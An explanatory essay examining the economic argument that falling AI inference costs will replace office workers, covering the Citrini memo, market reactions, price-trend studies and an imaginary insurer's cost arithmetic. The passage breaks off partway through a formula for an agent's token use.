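# Near-Zero Inference Costs and the Replacement of Office Workers by AI: The Bear Case Examined

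## The argument and its six premises

The bear case for office work rests on two trends. Running an AI model costs less each year for the same quality of output, and the best models are taking on longer and harder work. If both trends continue, the argument goes, companies will find it cheaper to hand AI one office task after another, then whole departments, and eventually most of the running of the enterprise. Economists, AI executives and investors have all made versions of this argument. The version that reached the most people came from a small investment research firm in February 2026, and its scenario ends in a stock-market crash.

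### Tokens, agents and the bill

The models in question are large language models: programs that developers train on huge quantities of text and that then produce text, computer code or instructions to other software. Training is a large cost that comes before anyone can use the model. Inference, which means running the trained model to produce output, costs something every time. The argument turns on inference because a company pays for it again with every letter or spreadsheet, much as it pays a clerk again for every hour. (The two costs are not wholly separate, since a developer has to recover the training bill somehow, and the price of inference is the obvious place.)

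A model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Providers quote prices per million tokens and usually charge less for text the model reads than for text it writes. At $10 per million tokens written, a letter of 750 words, or roughly 1,000 tokens, costs one cent. Some models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and customers generally pay for that text too. Many office workers use AI under a flat monthly subscription, but their provider still bears the cost of each token.

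An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. It works in a loop, reading the state of the task, taking an action such as opening a file or filling in a form, and then reading the result to choose the next action. Each pass feeds much of the earlier record back into the model, so an agent that writes two pages may have read several hundred. The one-cent letter is therefore a poor guide to the price of a finished piece of office work.

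### An imaginary claims department

This example uses an imaginary insurer and round numbers. The insurer has 100 claims handlers, who each cost $60 an hour and work 1,600 hours a year. Together they work 160,000 hours a year and cost $9.6 million. Each claim takes 30 minutes, so they settle 320,000 claims a year at $30 each.

They also mishandle one claim in a hundred, perhaps by paying for damage the policy excluded, and each error loses the company $500. That comes to 3,200 errors and $1.6 million a year, or an average of $5 a claim. The full human cost is then $35 a claim, or $11.2 million a year. An AI system has to cost less than $35 a claim, including the cost of its own errors and the people who supervise it.

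In the department, a task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as reading the customer's report of the loss, checking it against the policy, ringing the customer or authorising a payment. A job is the bundle of tasks that one person does and is responsible for. A business function, such as claims or payroll, is the part of a company that produces one kind of result. It includes all the jobs, software, rules and managers in that part.

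These levels are easy to confuse because suppliers of AI tend to count tasks, while the public worries about jobs. Amrish Singh, who runs Liberate, a start-up that sells AI to insurers, reported about 2.8 million automated actions a month in the Fortune article *The week the AI scare turned real* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Converting that figure into jobs would require knowing how many actions a claim takes and which ones people still perform. Singh estimated that $25 of every $100 spent on handling a claim goes on operating expenses such as answering calls and emails, and he expected human adjusters to keep the work that needs judgment. That is a notable concession from someone who sells automation, although he also has reasons not to alarm his customers' staff.

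### What a bear case is, and who loses

A bear case is an account of how an investment, or a whole economy, could go badly. Investors compare it with a bull case, in which things go well, and a base case, the outcome they think most likely. They can write a detailed bear case without believing it. James van Geelen, whose essay set off the February debate, told the Bloomberg podcast *Odd Lots* that an investor is most uncomfortable "when you can't see the bear case at all", according to StationLM's transcript, *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026).

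In this scenario, companies that own chips and data centres profit, as do employers that cut their payrolls early, though only for a while. Office workers lose their salaries or see them fall. Sellers of software priced per employee lose revenue next. An insurer that cuts its claims handlers from 100 to 20 needs only 20 licences, and cheap AI programming may let it write its own replacement software and cancel those too. Lenders are exposed to both losses, because they have lent to households based on professional salaries and to software companies based on subscription revenue. Firms that depend on consumer spending also suffer, because their customers include the people out of work.

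### The Citrini memo

Van Geelen, a former paramedic, founded Citrini Research in 2023. On Sunday 22 February 2026, he and Alap Shah, managing partner of the investment firm Lotus Technology Management, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay of about 7,000 words. It is written as a research memo from June 2028 explaining how a crash came about. The social media post that launched the essay drew 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*. In the preface, which appears in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, the two men called the essay "a scenario, not a prediction" and said they hoped to prepare readers for "left tail risks", meaning unlikely and very bad outcomes.

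In the scenario, AI keeps improving, companies that adopt it report record profits, and the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, climbs to 8,000. The profits come partly from layoffs, and companies spend the savings on more AI, which allows further layoffs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, reported that white-collar workers make up half of American employment and account for roughly three quarters of discretionary spending. So when they stop spending, sales fall, and companies look for more costs to cut. Van Geelen and Shah called this a "negative feedback loop with no natural brake".

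In the memo, displaced workers have few other jobs to move to. People found new kinds of work that machines could not do in earlier technological revolutions, but here AI also improves at the tasks people would turn to next. Professionals therefore drift into gig work and push down wages there, while measured national output still looks healthy. Van Geelen and Shah coined the phrase "ghost GDP" for production that is counted in the national accounts but whose income never passes through households, because machines don't buy anything.

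Two further chains of events spread the damage. In one, consumers' own agents compare every price and look for ways around every fee, which ruins businesses that profit from customers' impatience or habit: delivery apps, travel booking sites, and card networks whose merchants pay 2 to 3 per cent on each purchase. In the other, software companies owned by private equity funds default on their loans once customers can build the same programs with AI, and doubts then spread to the $13 trillion of American home mortgages, including those of borrowers with excellent credit records. Carson Group's *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom* lists a recession from the second quarter of 2027 among the imagined events. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2 per cent, 0.3 points above expectations, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 per cent from its October 2026 high. Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) gives the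 same figures. Van Geelen and Shah nevertheless wrote in their closing passage, which a member of an investors' forum copied out (james22, in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*), that "repricing is not the same as collapse" and that the economy could find a new equilibrium.

The memo's argument depends more on what AI can do than on what it costs. Van Geelen added the point about cost when he defended the memo on *Odd Lots* five days later. He said the cost of inference per intellectual task had fallen perhaps 10 to 30 times over the past year, so a task that was uneconomic in the first quarter of 2026 might be economic by the third. He also said that the time agents can work alone on complex tasks had grown in two years from two minutes to somewhere between eight and sixteen hours. He was loosely describing what researchers call a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in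 human working time, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually half the time. The bear case now combines falling costs with lengthening tasks, and the crash is one possible outcome.

Van Geelen gave the scenario a probability of 10 to 15 per cent, so it is a misreading to cite Citrini as having forecast a collapse. His firm's later advice fits the low number. In June 2026, Citrini (2026) told subscribers in *Macro Memo* that it remained "medium-term bullish on the US economy and US equities".

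### The week that followed

On Monday 23 February the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by more than 800 points, or 1.66 per cent. Several companies that the memo had named as victims fell further. DoorDash, the delivery app, closed 6.6 per cent lower, and Visa, American Express and the investment firm Apollo also fell. SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026) named causes besides the memo for the day's losses. IBM's fall of 13 per cent followed a post by the AI developer Anthropic about using its model Claude to modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs on many IBM mainframes. The Supreme Court had also struck down most of President Trump's tariffs over the weekend, and Trump had responded with new ones.

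Investors had already been selling the supposed losers from AI for weeks. On 12 February the S&P 500 fell 1.6 per cent in one such sell-off, as Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) described the February dip as perhaps the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction", and "partly" seems right. According to Oninvest, Van Geelen thought the essay had given a focus to investors who were already anxious, and said he would not have made it free if he had known how shares would react. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose 1.1 per cent on the Tuesday. These movements show that many investors found the argument hard to dismiss, but they are not evidence that it is sound.

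Professional opinion was mostly hostile. Claims Journal (2026) collected the replies. Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called the memo "an interesting piece of science fiction" that broke basic rules of economic accounting. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank found more narrative and emotion in it than evidence, but allowed that it might still turn out right. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published the most widely quoted rebuttal, which rested on the cost of computing power and the way productivity gains return to the economy as spending (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). In *Good Things Are Good*, the journalist Josh Barro objected that a crash from too much productivity made little sense. On the other side, Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American housing before 2008, shared the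 essay with the comment "And you think I’m bearish" (Stocktwits, 2026, *Michael Burry Cites This Interesting Thought Experiment From Citrini Research On AI*).

The wider dispute is older than the memo and does not depend on it. Tawil (2026) sorted the participants into three camps in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large share of white-collar labour within about a decade. Tawil put Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the economist Anton Korinek in this camp. Amodei has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. The "patient", including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect change to take several decades because models are unreliable and organisations are slow to adapt. The "excited", such as the venture capitalist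 Marc Andreessen, expect AI to create more work than it destroys.

People do not fit neatly into these camps. Tawil listed the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu among the patient, yet by July Acemoglu thought 10 per cent of jobs were likely to be displaced within a decade, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*. That same month, Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect on the American labour market so far, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*.

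### The six premises

Tawil reduced the alarmed position to three premises: AI will become able to do most tasks in most white-collar professions, employers will adopt it quickly and lay people off, and new jobs will not make up the difference. That is a fair summary, but it includes price only as one of several reasons employers would prefer AI, and "adopt it quickly" combines at least three separate claims. The argument from cheap inference is easier to test when divided into six premises.

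1. A given AI capability keeps getting cheaper. The measure is the fixed-capability price, the lowest price at which a buyer can get a given level of performance at a given date. It can fall steeply while the frontier price, the price of using the best models available, stays flat or rises.
2. A finished task costs less than the wage for it. Dividing the inference cost of a task by the cost of paying a person to do it gives the cost ratio, which has to be below one. For a claim, the human cost in that sum is $30.
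3. The work is reliable enough. Failed attempts, checking, rework and missed errors all cost money, and adding them to the inference bill gives the cost per accepted task, the full cost of one usable result. In the claims department the human figure to set against it is $35.
4. Fitting AI into a company is cheap. Integration cost is what the company spends on data access, connections to its software, redesign of its processes, security and upkeep.
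5. Automated tasks add up to whole jobs and whole companies. The alternative is partial automation, in which AI does part of a task and people do the rest. A single bottleneck task, one that AI cannot do and that limits the output of the whole process, may be enough to keep people in place.
6. No new demand for human work makes up the loss. Much here depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent.

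The conclusion that enterprises will run mostly on AI and office workers will have no other jobs to move to depends on all six premises. If the first fails and prices stop falling, companies can still automate the tasks that are profitable to automate at today's prices, but the range of such tasks stops growing, except where models improve at the same price. If the second fails for a task, a person is cheaper. The third is a separate condition because errors can cost more than AI saves. If AI settles claims for ten cents each but gets one in ten wrong, at $500 an error, each claim costs the insurer just over $50 on average, compared with the handler's $35.

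The fourth premise matters even if inference is free. The department costs $11.2 million a year, so no system can save more than that each year, and an integration project that costs several times as much will take years to pay for itself. If the fifth fails, for example because someone still has to ring every customer, the insurer needs staff in proportion to its claims, however fast the other steps become. If the sixth fails, the handlers lose these jobs and find others. Cheaper claims handling will not increase the number of burst pipes, so the new work would probably have to come from outside the claims department, perhaps from kinds of insurance that were once too expensive to administer, or from another industry.

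The argument needs all six premises to hold, so it is weaker than it feels. If the premises were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only 26 per cent (0.8 to the sixth power). At 90 per cent each, it would be 53 per cent. But the premises are not really independent, because one large improvement in the models would lower the cost of a finished task, reduce errors, make integration easier and remove bottlenecks at once. A reader who accepts this should put the joint probability higher than simple multiplication gives. The correct calculation multiplies the chance of each premise given that the earlier ones hold, and much of the disagreement between alarmed and patient observers is about those conditional chances.

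### Three conclusions of different strength

People who discuss the bear case often conflate three claims. The mildest is that AI will do many office tasks. It requires the first three premises to hold for those tasks, and integration to be cheap enough to make automating them worthwhile. In the claims department, software would read the loss reports and draft the letters while the handlers did the rest, and the insurer may still employ all 100 handlers.

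A stronger claim is that whole business functions lose most of their staff. This requires cheap integration across the entire function and the fifth premise in full. It also requires the sixth premise to hold within that function, since a department whose output grew tenfold might keep its people even after AI took over most of each task. These losses could happen without a recession. Tawil gave the example of a supermarket that replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one attendant. Output per worker rises and employment at the checkouts falls, while the economy carries on.

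The strongest claim, and the one that made the Citrini memo famous, is that the economy contracts. The six premises together do not establish this unless lost salaries also reduce total spending by more than cheaper goods, spending out of profits and government action can restore. Axios questioned whether Washington would stand by while unemployment climbed, and a reader commenting on Citrini Research's site asked why prices would not fall along with incomes. Krishna Guha of the investment bank Evercore replied to the memo that he thought it highly unlikely that the economy as a whole would develop as van Geelen and Shah imagined, even if the technology and the behaviour of individual firms did.

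Guha's point also limits what most of the February rebuttals achieved. Yared and Barro disputed the crash, the weakest part of the memo. Even if an economist proved that total spending would hold up and the stock market would recover, the 100 claims handlers would be just as likely to lose their jobs.

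## How fast AI gets cheaper, and what could stop the fall

A "near zero" cost of AI can mean different things. Some people mean a large percentage fall, such as 90 per cent in a year. Others mean that the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, is close to zero, as it is for a film download. Inference doesn't meet that definition, because every token takes time on an expensive chip and uses electricity. Employers care whether the cost is small compared with a wage, and the bear case depends only on that.

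Suppose inference for one claim at the imaginary insurer costs $300. A 90 per cent fall brings it to $30, the same as the handler, so the insurer saves nothing. A second 90 per cent fall, to $3, saves $27 a claim, or $8.64 million a year across 320,000 claims. A third, to 30 cents, saves a further $2.70 a claim, or $864,000 a year. Before counting errors and integration, only the second fall changes the business, because it takes the cost of the task well below the wage.

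### The price of a fixed capability

The price per token is a poor measure of how fast AI gets cheaper, because a newer model may use several times as many tokens on the same question. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) instead calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, or standard test, on a particular model at a particular date. They multiplied the number of tokens each model had used on the benchmark by the lowest token prices listed between April 2024 and November 2025. The token counts came from the research group Epoch AI, and the prices from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The three benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software).

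To compare like with like, they fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(price of the test) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time in years

The logit of a score S is ln(S / (1 − S)), which stretches the scale near 100 per cent, where each extra point is harder to gain. The key number, c, is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price among models with the same score. The price falls by a factor of e to the power −c each year, so a c of −1.67 means a 5.3-fold fall. The main analysis excludes any model if an earlier one was both cheaper and higher-scoring, since a sensible buyer would ignore it.

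The price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year for the science questions, 11.7 for mathematics and 4.7 for software, and the overall estimate was 5 to 10. The 90 per cent confidence intervals are wide, running from 2.4 to 11.5 for science and from 5.3 to 25.9 for mathematics. For software, with only 13 data points, the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data are consistent with a price rise. The least certain estimate is therefore for the task most like office work, since fixing bugs in a large program resembles it more than answering exam questions does.

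The rate also depended on how capable the models were. The price fell by a factor of 31 a year for models with the highest science scores, but only 1.7 for those with the lowest. If inference for a task costs ten times the wage, it would fall to the wage in about eight months at the faster rate and in more than four years at the slower one.

Earlier estimates were higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the price of performance at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. A 2025 study by Epoch AI put the fall at anywhere from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Epoch AI's later *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns in a footnote that the older study took no account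 of reasoning models, which write at length before answering, and that its benchmarks were probably easy to game. The estimate by Gundlach and colleagues is a better guide to the future, since it counts the extra tokens reasoning models use and leaves out the first plunge in prices.

Epoch AI also gave an example in which the number of tokens fell while the price per token rose. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini generated 43 million tokens to get about 27 per cent of them right in April 2025, and its GPT-5.2 generated 5 million to do the same in December. Tokens from the newer model cost a little more than three times as much, so the bill fell roughly 3 times rather than nearly 9. A threefold fall over eight months is equivalent to about 5 times a year, the bottom of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found.

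Prices have sometimes fallen abruptly since then. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its best model, on 3 September 2026 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. On 29 September it released GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 and $10. According to eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026), OpenAI described Sol as nearly matching Astra at a fifth of the price. Woolf (2026) used Sol and also found its performance comparable, as reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. Sol may still be much worse than Astra on the hardest work, and one pair of models doesn't establish a trend. Even so, a buyer who had budgeted for Astra in early September could have cut the bill by 80 per cent within four weeks by switching to Sol.

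### Where the savings come from

Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes by studying open-weight models. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and when a developer publishes them, any company with suitable chips can run the model and sell access to it. Competition among these hosts should keep profit margins thin, so their prices should follow costs. For open models, the price fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year in science and 4.7 in mathematics. Chips of equal performance became about 30 per cent cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. They attributed the remaining factor of about 3 to algorithms, by which they meant every improvement that lets a model do the same work with less computation.

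Shrinking profit margins contributed a factor of roughly 1.2 for science and 2.5 for mathematics, estimated by dividing the fall for all models by the fall for open ones. The factors multiply, so for science 3.2 × 1.4 × 1.2 gives the overall fall of a little over 5. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) used a different method and found that chips contributed practically nothing, but both studies attribute most of the fall to software.

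One of the main techniques is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate worked answers written by a large one. The small model needs far less arithmetic for each token. A related technique is to build a large model out of many specialised parts and use only a few of them at a time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has a model with 671 billion parameters (another word for weights) that uses only 37 billion for each token, which Du counted as an 18-fold saving in computation.

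Developers also train models to answer in fewer tokens. Anthropic considerably shortened its Claude models' reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries.

Costs also fall when providers get better at serving, which means running a finished model for many customers. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks the guesses in one pass, which is quicker than writing them one by one. In caching, the provider keeps the results of processing text that the model has already read. Caching matters a great deal for agents, which reread the record of their work at every step. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it cut the price of cached text by 75 per cent, and Woolf estimated that this made the model 70 to 75 per cent cheaper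 for coding agents. That looks like an upper limit, since it assumes cached text makes up almost the whole bill, although newly written tokens had cost 50 times as much as cached ones. The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* reported another serving improvement in June. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reported that OpenAI credited better inference and caching for its September price cuts.

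A provider with lower costs could simply keep the difference. Competition is what passes it on to customers, who can often switch models by changing one setting. In late July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model, by 80 per cent. On a chart that OpenAI itself published, Woolf noted, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have been better value without the cut. On 22 September OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other, according to Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*

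Some of these savings are bound to run out. Competition can remove a profit margin only once. Epoch AI expects that below a certain size a model will be too small to work well as a general agent, however well it is distilled. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do unusually well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in price may overstate the fall for office work. If the only remaining improvement were chips getting 30 per cent cheaper each year, prices would halve about every two years. After five years the same work would cost a sixth as much, compared with about one three-thousandth if prices fell 5-fold each year.

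### What the best models cost

The frontier price has moved quite differently. The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens. The Fable prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the Astra prices from ModelIndex's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), and the Gemini prices from Google Cloud's price list. The other three come from Woolf.

| Model | Price from | Text read | Cached text | Text written |
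|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | December 2026 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | September 2026 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | September 2026 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

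The price of OpenAI's most expensive mainstream model has risen sharply since August 2025, when GPT-5 came out at $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. GPT-5.2 followed in December at $1.75 and $14, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30, and GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50. In 13 months, the price of reading had risen eightfold and the price of writing fivefold. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at 20 per cent less than Astra, according to *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026). Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Fable, $8 and $40.

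Over a longer period, flagship prices show no clear direction. The investment firm a16z noted in 2024 that o1, then OpenAI's leading model, cost $60 per million tokens written, the same as GPT-3 at its launch in 2020. Du grouped models by their price for text read and calculated how long prices took to halve in each group. The half-life was 1.10 years for cheap models, below $0.50 per million tokens, and 1.55 years for the middle group. For flagships, above $5, it was 3.59 years, but the fitted curve explained only 3 per cent of the variation in prices, so that estimate is very unreliable.

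These half-lives imply a much slower fall than Gundlach and colleagues measured. With a half-life of 1.10 years, prices fall by less than half each year. Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, Du followed price brackets rather than a fixed level of performance, so a buyer in the cheap bracket was getting a much better model each year for a somewhat lower price. Using brackets also misses some of the fall, because a model that drops below $5 no longer counts as a flagship. The curves for the two cheaper groups also fit poorly, explaining only 19 and 31 per cent of the variation.

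The cost of using the best model could rise even if the price per token stayed flat. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading model on their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. In their example, if inference becomes 10 times cheaper but the next improvement in score takes 100 times as much inference, the record-breaking run costs 10 times as much as the last one. When they held spending constant, progress on the science questions was about half as fast. Progress in mathematics and software depended much less on extra spending.

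The frontier matters to the bear case mainly because its capabilities take time to become cheap. An insurer that needs the best model to settle a difficult claim pays a high and possibly rising price. If it can wait a year, the same ability may cost a fifth or a tenth as much. Most claims probably don't need the best model. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, put mid-priced models at 90 per cent of flagship capability for a sixth of the cost, and Anthropic recommends the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. The missing 10 per cent will still matter a lot for some claims, depending on what an error costs.

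### Are investors paying part of the bill?

An insurer that dismisses its claims handlers because inference is cheap will be in trouble if the price is only promotional. *the tokenmaxxing hangover*, from the newsletter mimetiq, argued that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all sell inference below cost to win customers, while investors cover the difference. Tunguz (2026) looked at three years of prices in *The Unsustainable Subsidy* and found that both flagship and budget models had become cheaper and then more expensive again.

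Some discounts are openly temporary. Gemini 4 Carbon cost half its present price until 30 November, and Google Cloud has announced that it will double the price of the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027.

Codesota (2026) replied with a calculation. A subscriber paying $200 a month can use tokens that would cost $14,000 at list price. If the provider at least breaks even on that subscriber, serving the tokens costs no more than 1.4 per cent of the list price (200 ÷ 14,000), and companies paying list price are charged far more than their tokens cost to serve. But the calculation assumes that the provider breaks even, and a sceptic would call selling $14,000 of tokens for $200 a subsidy. Codesota conceded that providers might well lose money on their heaviest users, as gyms do on members who come every day, so the calculation settles little about whether prices are subsidised.

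Prices for open-weight models are better evidence of what inference costs. A company that hosts somebody else's model has to pay for its chips and has no frontier model of its own to promote. Its investors may tolerate losses for a while, but any rival with the same chips can run the same weights and see what they cost to run. A constant subsidy also wouldn't explain why prices keep falling. For subsidies alone to cut prices more than fourfold every year, they would have to grow every year until the hosts were giving away nearly everything.

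Suppose providers are subsidizing inference that costs them three times the list price, and tomorrow they start charging the full cost. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the price of a given capability would return to its level of six to eight months earlier. This would hurt companies with large token bills and ruin some start-ups, but it would not reverse the downward trend.

Training costs are a more serious worry, because developers have to recover them and price wars make that harder. If investors lost patience, developers would probably train fewer large models, and progress at the frontier would slow. Existing open-weight models would remain available at the cost of running them. The subsidy objection therefore weakens the expectation that AI will soon do harder work more than it weakens the claim that present abilities will stay cheap. For now, commercial pressure still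 favours low prices. Forlini reported that Anthropic was trying to revive its revenue growth before its stock-market listing.

### Scarce chips and the Jevons effect

In its reply to the Citrini memo, Citadel Securities (2026) argued that replacing white-collar workers on a large scale would take many times more computing power than the world now uses. Chips, data centres and electricity are limited in the short run, so the extra demand would raise the price of computing. If computing came to cost more than human labour for some tasks, companies would keep people on those tasks. The firm called this limit "a natural economic boundary".

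The logic is sound, but a chip shortage would protect fewer workers than it may seem to. Buyers would bid for chips according to how much money they could save with them, so even at high prices companies would keep automating tasks that take little computing and replace a lot of expensive labour. The shortage would mainly protect workers in tasks where AI needs a great deal of computing to replace cheap labour. It would also take time to develop and would ease as suppliers added capacity.

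How far a shortage raises the price of inference depends on how well providers use their chips. In simplified form:

price per token = (hourly rent of a chip ÷ tokens it produces in an hour) × the provider's markup

For example, if a chip rents for $6 an hour and produces 10 million tokens an hour, a million tokens cost 60 cents before any markup. If better software doubles the chip's output, the rent can double without changing the price per token. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, rents would have to triple every year to keep the price of a fixed capability from falling.

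Six months after the February note, the same trading firm reported in *Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026) that the average price of tokens, weighted by use, had fallen 40 per cent since the end of June, even though strong demand had raised rents for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. The rent of an H100, an older Nvidia chip, fell 41 per cent from its peak in May and then recovered 20 per cent from its June low. The newer B200 cost about $6.17 an hour to rent, more than at its May peak.

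Prices for long-term contracts didn't point to a lasting shortage either. In mid-July, renting an H100 for immediate use cost about 13 per cent more than committing to one for 36 months. If buyers had expected a severe shortage, they would have paid extra to secure chips for three years. The discount is only weak evidence of plentiful supply, though, because part of it reflects how quickly chips age.

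Flight attributed the strong demand to the Jevons effect. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because cheap power had many new uses. For tokens, the effect means that a lower price raises consumption enough to increase total spending. If the price halves and companies buy three times as many tokens, they spend 50 per cent more. In terms of the sixth premise, the elasticity of demand for tokens is above one.

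His best evidence came from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and can see what more than 70,000 firms spend. From June to July 2026, AI spending per employee rose 49 per cent among the top 1 per cent of firms, 25 per cent among the top 10 per cent, and 9 per cent at the median. If the whole 40 per cent fall in prices had come in that month, the top 1 per cent would have bought about 2.5 times as many tokens per employee as in June (1.49 ÷ 0.6).

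I would not be safe, however, to credit the price cuts with all of this growth.

OpenAI and Anthropic released better models in the same weeks, and companies may have spent more because AI could do more. Woolf gave that explanation for data from Vercel, which passes customers' requests on to many models. Vercel's cost per token had fallen to 43 per cent of its April level by October, while total spending rose. Flight's ranking is also a problem because it sorted firms by AI spending per employee. The top 1 per cent in July may not be the same firms as in June, and any firm with an unusual burst of spending is likely to be included.

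The spending is also very uneven. Between October 2023 and July 2026, monthly AI spending per employee rose by $6,542 among the top 1 per cent of firms and by $9.63 at the median. Since one of the imaginary claims handlers costs $8,000 a month, the increase at the top firms is comparable to a handler's monthly cost, while the median increase would pay for about ten minutes of a handler's time.

Other figures fit the Jevons effect without proving it. GTMnow's *The Token Price Collapse (And Why AI Costs Still Increase)* reports that Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024 and more than 3.2 quadrillion two years later, a 330-fold rise. A million tokens from a model as good as GPT-4 cost $30 at the start of that period and less than 50 cents by the end. However, customers do not always choose the best models. A Ramp economist told Fortune (2026) that average token prices fell partly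 because of price cuts and partly because customers moved to simpler models. The average price companies paid had already dropped from about $10 to $2.50 per million tokens in a year, according to Ramp figures in Backlist's *Enterprise token prices fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million* (2026).

If that move to cheaper models outweighs the growth in use, the danger is a glut of chips rather than a shortage. Fortune reported a Morgan Stanley warning that up to $300 billion of bonds could be vulnerable because they finance companies that built data centres before signing up tenants. Defaults would hurt lenders and slow new construction, but the chips would still exist, and their new owners would have a strong incentive to rent them out cheaply.

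### Computing power for 10 million workers

Scarcity would matter more if each hour of office work took more inference. As a rough calculation, ten million office workers at 1,600 hours each work 16 billion hours a year. If AI uses $3.60 of inference to do an hour of that work, which is 3 per cent of a labour cost of $120 an hour, the total is $57.6 billion a year. If it uses ten times as much, or $36, the total is $576 billion.

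The hyperscalers, the companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run the largest cloud data centres, took $106.3 billion in cloud revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Flight. That is $425 billion at an annual rate. The smaller bill is less than 14 per cent of that annual figure, and cloud revenue grew by 15 per cent in that quarter alone. The larger bill is more than the full $425 billion. At the past year's growth rate of 43 per cent, the hyperscalers would need almost two and a half years to add revenue equal to that bill. Both comparisons are somewhat too favourable to AI, because cloud revenue also includes storage, databases and ordinary websites.

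The two cases also differ greatly in how far prices could rise before people became cheaper than AI. Against workers who cost $60 an hour, like the claims handlers, inference at $3.60 could rise to almost 17 times its price, while inference at $36 could rise by only two thirds. Citadel Securities' objection is therefore weak for work that AI does with little computing and strong for work that takes a lot of it, at least until better algorithms make the second kind cheaper.

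How quickly companies replace workers also affects the price of computing. If white-collar jobs make up half of America's roughly 160 million jobs, ten million people are only about an eighth of the white-collar workforce. Replacing all 80 million would cost $461 billion a year even at $3.60 an hour, more than the hyperscalers now earn from all their cloud customers. Companies that tried to do it within a year or two would run short of chips and bid up the price. Over a decade, chip makers would have time to build more, and if the computing needed for each task kept falling by a factor of 3 a year, the same work would need about a ninth as much after two years.

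## What a finished task costs compared with a wage

The imaginary insurer pays a handler $30 to settle a claim. Whether AI can do it for less depends on the price of each token and how many tokens the claim takes. Agents use many tokens, and developers keep building agents that can work for longer, so a task can cost more even as the price per token falls. Researchers disagree about whether AI has also been getting more expensive relative to the people it would replace.

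### How an agent runs up a bill

Suppose the insurer's agent starts each claim with 10,000 tokens of instructions, policy wording and the customer's report. It then takes 20 steps, such as opening a file, looking up a repair price or drafting a letter. Each step adds 2,500 tokens to the record: the model writes 750 of them, and the insurer's software returns the rest. Since the model rereads this record at every step, the total it reads is

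tokens read = n × s + a × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

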